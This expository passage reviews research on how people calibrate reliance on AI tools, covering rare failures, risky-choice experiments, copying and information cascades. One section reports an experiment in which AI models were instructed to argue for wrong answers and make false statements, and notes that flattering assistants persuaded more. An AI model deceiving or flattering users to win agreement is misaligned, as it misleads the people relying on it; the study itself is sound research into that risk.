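The timing of a failure can also mislead users about how reliable a tool is. If the tool never changes, one failure in 500 uses is the same evidence whether it comes first or last. But a user who gives up after a failure in the first week never sees the 499 good answers that would have reassured her. If the failure comes after a year of good answers, she may no longer be checking, and even if she notices it, she may give it too little weight, as people often do with rare events. Both mistakes tend to last, because a user who has quit the tool or stopped checking its answers is unlikely to find out she was wrong.

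### Learning with and without feedback

Unlike an instrument panel, a chatbot can give arguments for its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how much to rely on an assistant that does this. They ran three experiments with American psychology students and a fourth with American adults recruited online.

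Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. Each question had two options, and participants got about half of the questions right. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser. In most conditions the adviser was an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make false statements. After each conversation, participants could change their answer.

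The first four conversations established the assistant's track record. A helpful assistant argued for the correct answer every time, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, the assistant always argued against the participant's original answer, regardless of its record. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows the share of participants who switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

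| Experiment | Outcome feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 people) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (420 people) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (263 people) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant was unsure about, so people were easy to persuade. Participants who got feedback followed the helpful assistant more than the unhelpful one, but 61% still followed an assistant they had just seen get four out of four questions wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference to whether people followed it.

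In the third experiment, a harder test, the researchers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. The last question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, on average 95%, so the assistant was always wrong in the last conversation. With feedback, the helpful assistant talked 67% of people out of their correct answer, and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the helpful assistant and 48% for the unhelpful one. This shows that people without feedback did not learn to avoid the worse assistant, but not that they preferred it, because the difference could easily be chance.

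Readers usually take the 67% as a sign of calibration, since people relied more on the assistant with the better record, but it also measures how vulnerable they were to its first failure. They had seen the assistant answer four questions in a row correctly, and had learned that they themselves were wrong on two of them despite feeling confident. Deferring to the assistant on the fifth question was reasonable, but it led most of them into an error they would have avoided on their own. Users who have learned from experience that a tool is reliable are in the same position when it fails intermittently.

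The third experiment also included a version in which the assistant stated an answer without any conversation. With feedback, 25% of people followed the helpful assistant and 6% followed the unhelpful one. Without feedback, 19% and 16% did. People thus learned from the assistant's record in much the same way as when it conversed with them, but the assistant was more persuasive when it argued, whether its record was good or bad. Across the experiments, assistants that flattered people early in the conversation were also more likely to persuade them.

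Participants without feedback could partly tell when the assistant was wrong. When it disagreed with them during the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But resisting false answers did not make them more wary of the assistant later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

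In the second experiment, people with the unhelpful assistant said it was wrong more often than people with the helpful one did, but they followed it just as much. The same gap between what people said and what they did appeared with feedback. In the first experiment, people rated how likely they would be to follow the unhelpful assistant's advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7, even though most had just followed it.

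People were also poor at working out why the assistant was wrong. The unhelpful assistant had been instructed to mislead them, but those who had seen it fail four times thought it about equally likely that it was making mistakes. A user may therefore struggle to tell from her own experience whether a tool is working against her or is just bad at physics.

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either an AI model or another participant, and everyone received feedback. People with an AI adviser ended up agreeing with it in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for human advisers. In the last conversation, a good record raised the share of people who switched to the AI's answer from 55% to 90%, but it made little difference for human advisers (45% and 51%). This may be because human advisers often explained correct answers badly. When assigned a true answer, a third of them supported it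 with something false.

Participants trusted the AI adviser before they had seen how well it performed. In the first conversation, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, whereas human advisers persuaded 50%. After four correct answers, the AI persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues did find an increase, from 74% to 90%, when they accounted for how often the adviser was right, but they had not planned that comparison in advance. Overall, reliance started high and fell when feedback exposed failures. Participants must have already had this confidence when they arrived, perhaps from using other chatbots or from what people say about AI.

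High expectations of an AI tool can do harm when nothing corrects them. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave people transcripts of a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI adviser's guess and could switch to it. The worst adviser was right only 20% of the time, below the 33% expected from random guessing. People who did not know this switched so often that they ended up with fewer correct answers than before. When the researchers told people the adviser's accuracy, their scores no longer fell. The best adviser was right 60% of the time and improved people's scores whether or not they knew its accuracy.

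Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the damage to people expecting too much from bad advisers. The remedy was a single number supplied by someone else, which a user without outcome feedback could not have worked out from the adviser's guesses.

### From five conversations to months of use

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants had five conversations in a single session, each lasting just over a minute on average. Nobody was paid for correct answers, and the assistants were wrong because the researchers had instructed them to be. People who use a chatbot for months, on questions that matter to them, may learn things these participants had no time to learn. A programmer might find, for example, that her assistant is good at writing tests but bad at handling dates.

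The failure rates were also extreme, with the assistants wrong in none, half or all of the first four conversations. An experiment this short can show how people learn from their own use about very frequent failures, under conditions that make learning easy or nearly impossible, but not how they learn about rare ones. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a person has only a 0.5% chance of seeing any failure in five uses.

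The result without feedback is more worrying for everyday use. If people do not become warier of an assistant that has been wrong every time, they are unlikely to become warier of one that is wrong once in 1,000 times, unless something outside the conversation alerts them. Over months, something often does, such as code crashing, a pharmacist objecting to the advice, or a colleague spotting a wrong figure. But Jones and colleagues point out that such feedback tends to be late and ambiguous, since a rejected job application or a failed business decision has many possible causes.

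The result with feedback is harder to extend to everyday use because the experiment automatically showed people the correct answer after every conversation, from a source they had little reason to doubt. In everyday use, people have to look for the answer themselves. The flight simulator experiments suggest that people check less as they get used to a tool that performs consistently and have other work to do, so over months of use they can see many more outcomes but check a smaller share of them.

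METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides some evidence about longer experience. Its paper *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for years. They completed 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, the tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer.

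These programmers were unusually well placed to judge, because they knew the code and the work and had done comparable tasks with and without AI. But people can't notice a slowdown the way they notice a crash. Every task was different, so a programmer who took two hours with AI could not see how long the same task would have taken without it. Detecting the difference requires recorded times from many tasks. The same is true of any failure that makes results somewhat worse on average.

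METR reported a different result in February 2026, from a follow-up study with newer tools. Programmers who had also taken part in the first study were an estimated 18% faster with AI, although the plausible range ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR did not trust this estimate much, because some programmers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, to avoid working without AI. It thought the true benefit was probably larger.

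The original slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current coding tools, but it is still good evidence that skilled people can use a tool for a long time and be wrong about whether it helps them. The tools may since have improved enough to make the programmers' optimism accurate, even if the programmers are no better at judging them. The refusals in the follow-up make this harder to find out, because researchers can't compare a programmer's work with and without AI if the programmer will no longer work without it.

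## Rare losses in one's own and other people's outcomes

A coding assistant that saves a programmer a few minutes on almost every task can still waste more of her time than it saves if it deletes files she needs once in several hundred tasks. To judge such a tool, she has to weigh frequent small gains against a rare large loss. Psychologists have studied how people do this mostly by giving them gambles for small sums of money.

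### Reading the odds or sampling them

People can learn about a risk by reading a summary of it or by seeing outcomes one at a time. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Parents who look it up read that up to one child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about one in 14,000 has seizures. Their doctor knows these figures too, but has vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure follow. The parents and the doctor may therefore disagree about the vaccine even though nobody is misinformed.

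In one experiment, 100 students chose between pairs of options. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, one for each option, and each press showed a random outcome from that button's option. They could press as often as they liked before choosing one option to play for money.

In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the 25 students who read these odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of the 25 who sampled outcomes instead.

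This difference is called the description-experience gap. People who read the odds tend to choose as if rare events were more likely than they are. Prospect theory, an influential account of risky choice, predicts this. People who sample tend to do the opposite, which psychologists call underweighting of rare events. Underweighting can lead people to take less risk when the rare event is a win. When students chose between a gamble with a rare win of 32 points and a certain gain of 3, 20% of those who sampled took the gamble, compared with 48% of those who read the odds.

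Small samples often miss rare events. The typical student pressed the buttons about 15 times, or roughly seven times each. The losing gamble had a 10% chance of a loss on each draw, so seven draws had a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of including no loss. Twelve of the 25 students saw the loss less often than its odds would predict, and any of them who drew from the gamble fewer than ten times never saw it at all. All 12 took the gamble, which was sensible because, as far as they could tell, it had no risk. Of the 13 who saw the loss at least as often as expected, six took the gamble.

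People may also give a rare event too little weight after seeing it, for example because recent outcomes influence them more than older ones. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws in half and found that the later half predicted 75% of choices and the earlier half only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes, so it can have little influence even on someone who has seen many outcomes.

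*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. On its simplest measure, the gap averaged about 10 percentage points. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certain outcome, but it almost disappeared when both options were gambles. The gap may therefore be small for many decisions about AI tools, because the alternative is usually to do the work oneself or ask another person, and both are also risky.

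### How much of the gap is sampling error

Warning people about a rare loss should help if they underweight it because they have never seen it, but may not do much if they have seen the loss and it barely affects their choices.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, obtained the original data and checked how many choices fitted prospect theory. When they used the true odds, the theory fitted only 27% of the choices of students who had sampled. When they used the frequencies each student had seen, it fitted 69%, slightly more than the 63% for students who had read the odds. Fox and Hadar concluded that almost the whole gap came from sampling error, which results from small samples and not from how people think. They repeated the experiment with 46 other students, whose estimates of the odds closely matched what they had seen.

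Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, added that the gap arises largely because people differ in which outcomes they know are possible. Someone who reads the odds knows that a loss of 32 points can happen, but someone who has pressed a button seven times and seen only zeros does not. Similarly, a programmer who has never heard of an assistant deleting files has little reason to make a backup before using one.

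Other researchers have tried to remove sampling error, for example by making the outcomes people see match the true odds, with conflicting results. Wulff and colleagues found that a gap remained, and Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, also argue that sampling error does not fully explain the gap. But Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap* (2016), found that the gap reversed when they controlled for sampling error.

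In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020) tested four possible causes in one experiment: sampling error, attitudes to unknown odds, the form in which people receive the odds, and imperfect memory. Only sampling error produced a significant gap by itself. Their statistical models suggested that a smaller gap might exist without sampling error, but also that people generally gave rare events too much weight, even after sampling.

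Missing the rare event is therefore the better established cause, at least when people sample freely and then choose once. It may be enough on its own to explain why people feel safe with an AI tool that rarely fails. Most users of such a tool have never seen it fail, so they would feel safe even if they correctly weighed everything they had seen.

### Overestimating a loss and risking it anyway

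People who use an AI tool make repeated choices and often see the results as they go. Barron and Yechiam (2009) studied such choices in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*. In their first experiment, 24 students each chose 100 times between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 15% chance of losing 20. Both options lost 3 points on average. After each choice, the screen showed the outcome of both options, so students saw every loss whether or not they had gambled. From round 51, they also estimated the chance that the gamble would lose in the next round.

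On average, the students put the chance of the loss at 27%, although it had come up in only about 16% of rounds so far. If the chance had been 27%, they would have lost an average of 5.4 points a round by gambling, nearly twice the certain loss. Yet they took the gamble 80% of the time in those same rounds, as if the loss were unlikely.

The sequence of outcomes makes these choices less odd. Every student saw the same sequence, with ten losses in the first 50 rounds and five in the last 50. In the rounds when students gave estimates, the gamble lost an average of two points a round and was the better choice. However, Barron and Yechiam found the same pattern in a second experiment with 40 students, where a computer drew the outcomes at random. Those students estimated the chance of a loss at 22%, when it was 15%, and still chose the gamble 81% of the time.

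In the first experiment, students were less likely to gamble in the round after a loss, even though they thought another loss was less likely then. Barron and Yechiam found something similar among Israeli students who had lived through two years of suicide bombings. One group reported being more cautious the day after a fatal attack than the day after a quiet day, while another group rated a further attack as less likely the day after one.

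Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, found the same combination of high estimates and frequent gambling, but doubted that people were contradicting themselves. Most participants seemed to believe that a loss was unlikely just after the previous one and more likely a few rounds later. Only 23% gave estimates that did not depend on when the last loss had occurred. Most participants (83%) gambled less in rounds where they gave a higher estimate.

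People who expect losses to follow a pattern can believe that losses are fairly common and still gamble most of the time, because in most rounds they don't expect one. Their mistake is thinking they can predict when a loss will come. Participants remembered the number of losses reasonably well, estimating about 15 when they had seen 18.

Either explanation could apply to people who call a chatbot unreliable and rely on it anyway, as some did in KFF's poll and in Pal and colleagues' interviews. Their general opinion may have little effect on what they do, because the chatbot's usual good answers influence them more. Or they may believe that it often makes things up but not expect it to do so in answer to their current question. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes then only repeats what they already believe. A warning that it often gets drug doses wrong might do more, because they would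 learn when to be careful.

Such users may also be making a sensible choice, if the answers are useful enough to justify some errors. The experiments can't show which explanation is right for chatbots, but they give a reason not to assume that people who call a tool unreliable in a survey use it cautiously.

### The hot stove effect

People can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a good option after one bad outcome. In 2001, Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a stove lid again, even a cold one.

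Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (2022), explain the effect with a standard model of trial-and-error learning. After each use of an option, the learner changes their estimate of its value by α × (outcome − estimate), where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Estimates for options they did not choose stay the same.

Suppose an assistant saves a programmer ten minutes nine times out of ten and loses her 30 minutes the rest of the time, for an average saving of six minutes per use. She starts with the correct estimate of six, and her first use fails. With a learning rate of 0.5, her estimate falls by 18 to −12. She now thinks the assistant wastes her time and stops using it, so nothing corrects the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, her estimate falls only to 2.4, and she keeps using it.

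The effect also depends on how strictly people stick to the option they currently think is best, which the model represents as β. Learners with a high β rarely return to an option that has disappointed them. In the simplest task that Toyokawa and Gaissmaier analyse, learners end up preferring the safe option, even though the risky one pays more, when α(1 + β) is greater than 2.

The resulting error is one-sided because programmers who overrate the assistant keep using it and eventually find out how good it is, while those who underrate it stop using it and don't find out. If 1,000 programmers tried this assistant and each gave up for good after any failure in the first five uses, about 410 would leave a tool worth keeping.

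The hot stove effect is less common when failures are rare, because few users see one early. But it can last a long time for the users it affects, and they would not notice if the company later fixed the fault.

The effect depends on people no longer seeing the outcomes of the option they have given up. It could not occur among Barron and Yechiam's students, because the screen kept showing them what the gamble would have paid. Outside the laboratory, people who still use a tool can provide some of the same information to those who have stopped.

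### Watching other people's outcomes

Other people's results could correct both mistakes. A colleague may have had a rare failure that the user has avoided by luck, or may usually get good results with a tool the user gave up on. In *Observing others' behavior and risk taking in decisions from experience*, Yechiam, Druyan and Ert (2008) predicted that when losses are rare, seeing the usual good outcomes would matter more, and people would take more risks.

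In the experiment, 100 students chose 400 times between a certain loss of 2 agorot (hundredths of an Israeli shekel) and a gamble. For half the students, the gamble lost 30 agorot one time in 20 and 1 agora otherwise. For the other half, it lost 4 agorot half the time and 1 agora otherwise. Both gambles cost about 2.5 agorot on average, so the safe option was better, and the screen always displayed the odds. Some students worked alone, while others could see a partner's choices and outcomes as they happened.

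Students who saw a partner's screen gambled more in both versions, and the increase was larger when losses were rare. In the rare-loss version, partners' choices also became more alike over time. A second experiment, with 32 students, used only the rare-loss gamble and let only one member of each pair see the other's screen. The students who watched took more risks than their partners. Those partners gambled 41% of the time, not much more than the 34% rate among students who had worked alone. The increase therefore seems to come from watching someone else, not from being watched.

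A student who has switched to the safe option loses 2 agorot every round but sees their partner lose only 1 agora in 19 out of 20 gambles. The student can also see the partner's 30-agorot losses, but these are so rare that the gamble looks better most of the time. Seeing the partner's results therefore brings students back to an option they had given up. This would correct the hot stove effect if they had been wrong to give up the gamble, but here they were right because it loses more on average.

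The evidence is modest. Only ten pairs saw each other's screens in each version, and the analysis treated partners as independent even though they influenced each other. The finding that rare losses made the effect larger only just reached statistical significance. But the result is surprising, because students with a partner made worse choices despite having more information about the gamble.

Gutoreva and Ludvig (2024), in *Risky Decisions from Personal and Observed Experience*, compared personal experience with watching someone else. One person drew 40 outcomes from two options while a partner watched beside them, and then each made a private choice. The pairs also swapped roles. In the first experiment, with 80 people, choices were consistent with underweighting rare outcomes 60% of the time after people drew for themselves and 54% after they watched, where 50% would mean no underweighting.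 In the second, 98 people chose gambles with a rare large win 37% of the time after drawing and 40% after watching. Neither difference was statistically significant.

These options involved no losses, so the experiments do not directly test how people learn about rare failures. They do suggest that people treat outcomes they watch much like their own. If so, a colleague's results give a user a larger sample, which is more likely to include a rare failure, but the user may still discount that failure.

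Other people can also change the risk itself. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) describes a game in which players in groups of four chose between two options for 60 rounds. The reckless option paid 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 points the other 2%. The responsible option paid nothing and was safe unless someone else in the group chose the reckless option, in which case it also had a 2% chance of losing 60 points. The instructions gave these odds in full, without calling either option reckless or responsible. Players chose the reckless option 91% of the time.

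That figure alone is weak evidence of underweighting. Once anyone else is reckless, the responsible option loses an average of 1.2 points a round and the reckless one only 0.22, so it makes sense to be reckless too. Plonsky and colleagues got clearer evidence by adding a third option, which usually paid 2 points but lost 19 points 10% of the time. This option was worse on average than the responsible one whatever the others did, yet players chose it 62% of the time, and reckless choices fell to 16%. Players knew the odds and still preferred the option that was best in most rounds.

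The players saw what each option had paid or would have paid them, but not each other's outcomes, so the game tests shared risk rather than social learning. Programmers who work on the same software share risk in this way. If one adds AI-written code without checking it, the others can lose their work however careful they are, so they have less reason to be careful.

Plonsky and colleagues suggest making safe behaviour more rewarding on ordinary days. During the Covid-19 pandemic, about 19% of the staff at an Israeli nursing home used a contact-tracing app on an average day. The share rose to about 74% when using the app let them join a shorter queue at the entrance. By the same reasoning, programmers may be more willing to test AI-written code if the tests also save them time when nothing is wrong.

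### Seeing only what other people choose

In Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's experiment, 585 people chose repeatedly between safer and riskier options online, 185 of them alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. Group members could see what the others chose but not what they earned. In three of the four tasks, taking risks paid more on average, so anyone who avoided risk after a few bad outcomes could expect to earn less.

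In Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's model, copying a cautious group can make people less cautious. A person's chance of choosing an option is a weighted average of the chance based on their own experience and a chance based on how many others are choosing it. Suppose a bad outcome has left someone with a 2% chance of trying the risky option in each round, while 30% of the group still choose it. If they give the group a weight of 10% and copy in proportion to what others do, their chance rises to 4.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%). Over 20 rounds, their chance of trying it again at least once rises from 33% to 63%.

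Most of the group in this example is cautious, but less so than the person who has just had a bad outcome. If that person tries the risky option again and it goes well, they may stay with it, and the others then see one more person choosing it. But very strong copying can leave a whole group stuck with the worse option.

Participants gave other people's choices a weight of about 10%, and those who gave them more weight took more risks in all four tasks. Where the risky option paid more on average, this made them less overcautious, although most people still took too few risks. In the fourth task, where the risky option paid less on average, copying made results slightly worse. The comparison between groups and individuals relies heavily on simulations using the fitted model, so it is less direct than one would expect from the number of participants.

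The table compares the experiments in which people could see what others did.

| What people saw | Better option on average | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A partner's choices and outcomes, as well as their own | Safe | More risk taking, which cost them money |
| A partner's outcomes instead of their own | Neither | No clear change |
| A group's choices | Risky | More risk taking, which helped |
| A group's choices | Safe | More risk taking, which did slight harm |

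Seeing other people take risks led people to the worse choice only when the safe option was better, so much of the apparent conflict comes from how the researchers set up the gambles. In both cases, people could not tell from the social information itself which kind of gamble they faced.

It probably also matters whether people see other people's choices or their outcomes. Seeing a colleague keep using a tool may prompt someone to try it again and learn from their own results. A colleague's outcomes contain more information, but if failures are rare, almost all the outcomes are good and can make the tool look safer than it is. No experiment here varied both what people saw and which option was better, so the separate effect of each remains uncertain.

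All of these results come from gambles, not AI tools. Players recognised every loss at once, the odds never changed, and most of the losses were far more frequent than one in 1,000. Users of AI tools may not notice a loss, whether their own or a colleague's, which would make a risky tool look even better.

Whether a colleague's example helps a user also depends on how often the assistant fails and how much time each failure wastes, which neither of them may know. Suppose an assistant saves two minutes whenever it works and wastes ten hours when it fails. It is worth using only if it fails in fewer than about one in 300 uses. If it fails once in 1,000 uses, a programmer whose colleagues persuade her to return to it saves about 1.4 minutes per use on average. If it fails once in 100, she loses about four minutes per use. Even at that higher rate, 37% of programmers would have seen no failure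 after 100 uses and would recommend the assistant just as sincerely.

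## Copying choices and following popularity

Testing five coding assistants properly could take a programmer weeks, but she can find out in a minute which one most of her colleagues use. If each of them tried several before choosing one, copying their choice gives her the benefit of their testing.

### Why copying can pay

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how likely a majority is to be right, a result now called the jury theorem. Suppose one of two assistants is better, and each programmer who tries both has a two in three chance of picking it. If three programmers choose independently, the majority picks the better assistant 74% of the time. With nine programmers the figure is 86%, and with 25 it is 96%. A newcomer who copies the majority of 25 is therefore much more likely to pick the better assistant than if she tried both herself.

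The theorem requires independent choices. If 24 of the 25 people install whatever the first one uses, the majority is right only 67% of the time, as often as one person. The theorem also requires each person to be right more than half the time, because if people are usually wrong, a bigger majority is even more likely to be wrong.

Rare failures violate the second condition. Suppose the question is whether an assistant ever deletes files, and it does so once in 1,000 uses. A programmer who has used it 100 times has only a 10% chance of having seen a deletion. Among 25 such programmers, there is a 92% chance that at least one has seen it, but less than a one in ten million chance that most of them have. If they voted on what they had seen, they would almost certainly declare the assistant safe.

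Copying can be very effective for questions that people can answer better by trying things out. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell et al., 2010) describes a computer tournament with a first prize of €10,000. The 104 entries were strategies for simulated players, who could choose among 100 actions with different payoffs that changed from time to time. In each round, a player could try a new action at random, watch what other players were doing, or perform an action it already knew. Only the third option earned anything, and players who earned more had more offspring.

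The winning strategy and the runner-up both learned almost entirely by watching others, although most theory at the time predicted that a mixture of copying and trial and error would do best. Copying won even though watching was error-prone and took as much time as trying something new, and players learned nothing new from 53% of their observations in the first stage. When the researchers reprogrammed the winner to learn only by trial and error, it came last among the ten finalists.

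Copying worked because players usually performed the best action they knew, so anyone watching saw actions already chosen over worse ones. If payoffs follow the tournament's distribution with a mean of 10, the better of two random actions averages 15, and the best of four averages about 21. Copying did badly in simulations where the researchers removed this filtering.

Colleagues filter AI tools in the same way, by dropping the ones that are slow or obviously bad. But they can only drop a tool for faults they have noticed. Players in the tournament learned an action's payoff by performing it, whereas a programmer can use an assistant happily for months without learning that it sometimes deletes files.

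### How copying destroys information

A crowd's choices are much less informative when its members have copied each other. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later choices add no information. Abhijit Banerjee and, independently, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that cascades can form even when everyone reasons perfectly.

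Suppose a new assistant is equally likely to be good or bad. Programmers decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each tries it briefly and forms an impression that is right two times in three. They can see earlier programmers' choices but not their impressions. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they toss a coin.

Suppose the assistant is bad. The first programmer has only her own impression to go on, so she adopts the assistant if she likes it, which has a one in three chance of happening. If she adopts it, the second programmer can infer that she liked it. He adopts it if he also likes it. If he doesn't, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin. His chance of following her is therefore 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, and the chance that both adopt the bad assistant is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9.

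The third programmer now sees two adopters. The chance of this is 5/9 if the assistant is good and 2/9 if it is bad, so the odds are 5 to 2 that it is good. If he dislikes it himself, the odds halve to 5 to 4, which still favours adopting, so he adopts it whatever his own impression. The fourth programmer knows this, so she learns nothing from his choice and faces the same odds as he did. She adopts it too, and so does everyone after her.

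There is also a 5/9 chance that the first two programmers both reject the assistant, which starts a cascade in the right direction. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the third programmer is in the same position as the first. The chance that a cascade eventually goes the wrong way is therefore 2/9 divided by 7/9, or 2/7 (about 29%). After ten programmers, the chance that no cascade has started is about one in 1,800.

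If people followed their own impression instead of tossing a coin when the evidence was balanced, the chance of a wrong cascade would be 20%. Under either rule, that chance does not shrink as more people join. With the coin toss, the ten-thousandth programmer chooses correctly about 71% of the time, less often than a majority of three programmers who decide independently.

All 10,000 programmers formed an impression of the assistant, so the missing information exists. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people can see earlier impressions as well as choices. In the second model, people can see that a programmer disliked the assistant even if she adopted it, and enough such impressions eventually change people's behaviour. A remark such as "I use it, but it keeps getting dates wrong" could therefore stop others from mistakenly copying the speaker's choice.

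Cascades are also fragile. In the example, 1,000 adopters are no stronger evidence than the first two, so the odds that the assistant is good remain 5 to 2. If someone then publishes an unfavourable test that is only as accurate as one programmer's impression, the odds fall to 5 to 4, and the next programmer's own impression again determines whether they adopt the assistant. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) review the theory since then and describe the same combination of inaccurate decisions and fragile mass behaviour.

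In 1997, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory. Students guessed which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each urn held two kinds of balls, and a different kind made up two thirds of each. Each student privately saw one ball, heard the earlier guesses, and then announced a guess. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the first guesses made copying rational, and some settled on the wrong urn.

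Later experiments suggest that people copy less than the model predicts. In 2010, Georg Weizsäcker combined data from 13 of these experiments and found that the average person went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's participants were similarly reluctant to copy, giving other people's choices a weight of only about 10%.

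This reluctance hurts the person who has it but helps those who choose later, because a choice based on someone's own evidence gives others new information. If all the programmers in the example followed their own impressions until one option was three choices ahead, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 29% to 11%. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* similarly argues that if enough people choose the better option even though it is less popular, their choices give others a reason to do the same, and that option can eventually overtake the more popular one.

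### Songs, upvotes and early luck

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether something is popular because it is good or because it was popular earlier. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this problem by running the same market several times. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

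The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to choose without any information about other people. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors who could see the download counts also saw the songs ranked by popularity.

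The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) gives the figures from both experiments. Unpredictability in the table is the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, or between two random halves of the visitors who chose independently.

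| Experiment | What visitors saw | Inequality (Gini) | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No download counts | 0.25 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 1 | Download counts, random order | 0.35 | 0.8 percentage points |
| 2 | No download counts | 0.20 | 0.4 percentage points |
| 2 | Download counts, ranked by popularity | 0.51 | 1.3 percentage points |

With 48 songs, the average share was 2.1%, so a typical difference of 1.3 percentage points was large. Quality still mattered, since the songs that people liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly and those they liked least rarely did well. Almost any result was possible for the rest.

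Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that popularity influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Some of the effect in the second experiment came from list position, since people tended to click on songs near the top whether or not they could see download counts.

Popularity looks less harmful here because people still judged each song for themselves. In a simulation of 100,000 listens, visitors eventually downloaded 51 of every 100 songs they tried, up from about 39 in a market of the original size, because following popularity had led them to better songs. But the hits still differed between simulated worlds, whereas without download counts those differences almost vanished.

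A listener can find out whether she likes a song in three minutes, but an AI tool that fails rarely will pass a short trial. The second step, in which people rejected songs they didn't like, therefore offers little protection against such a tool. Visitors to Music Lab also could not see how many people had tried a song and decided against it. A count of everyone who has ever installed an assistant is worse, because it counts as adopters even the people who went on to reject it.

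A single upvote can also raise later ratings. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. MIT News reports that the site was similar to Reddit and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers randomly gave some comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone. The first person to see a comment with the extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and such comments received ratings 25% higher on average.

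The fake downvotes had no lasting effect on average, because upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting them cancelled out the further downvotes they attracted. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers checked whether the fake votes had brought in different kinds of voters and found little sign of this. The fake votes did prompt more people to vote, but they also changed how often similar users upvoted rather than downvoted, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

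This asymmetry could be a problem for AI tools. Correcting the downvotes was right in the experiment because they were random. But if a chatbot's advice harms only people with kidney disease, healthy users who see a complaint about it may honestly think the complaint is unfair. If they vote it down or add praise, much as the news site's users corrected downvoted comments, they could bury a true warning.

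The experiment does not show how often this would happen. Upvotes led to more upvotes for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for comments on information technology, economics, general news or fun. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind Music Lab, suggested that the site's users might have been unusually positive. People who vote on a comment also have nothing at stake, unlike people choosing a tool for work. Star ratings for products have further problems, such as that only some buyers leave them.

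### Copiers need someone to test

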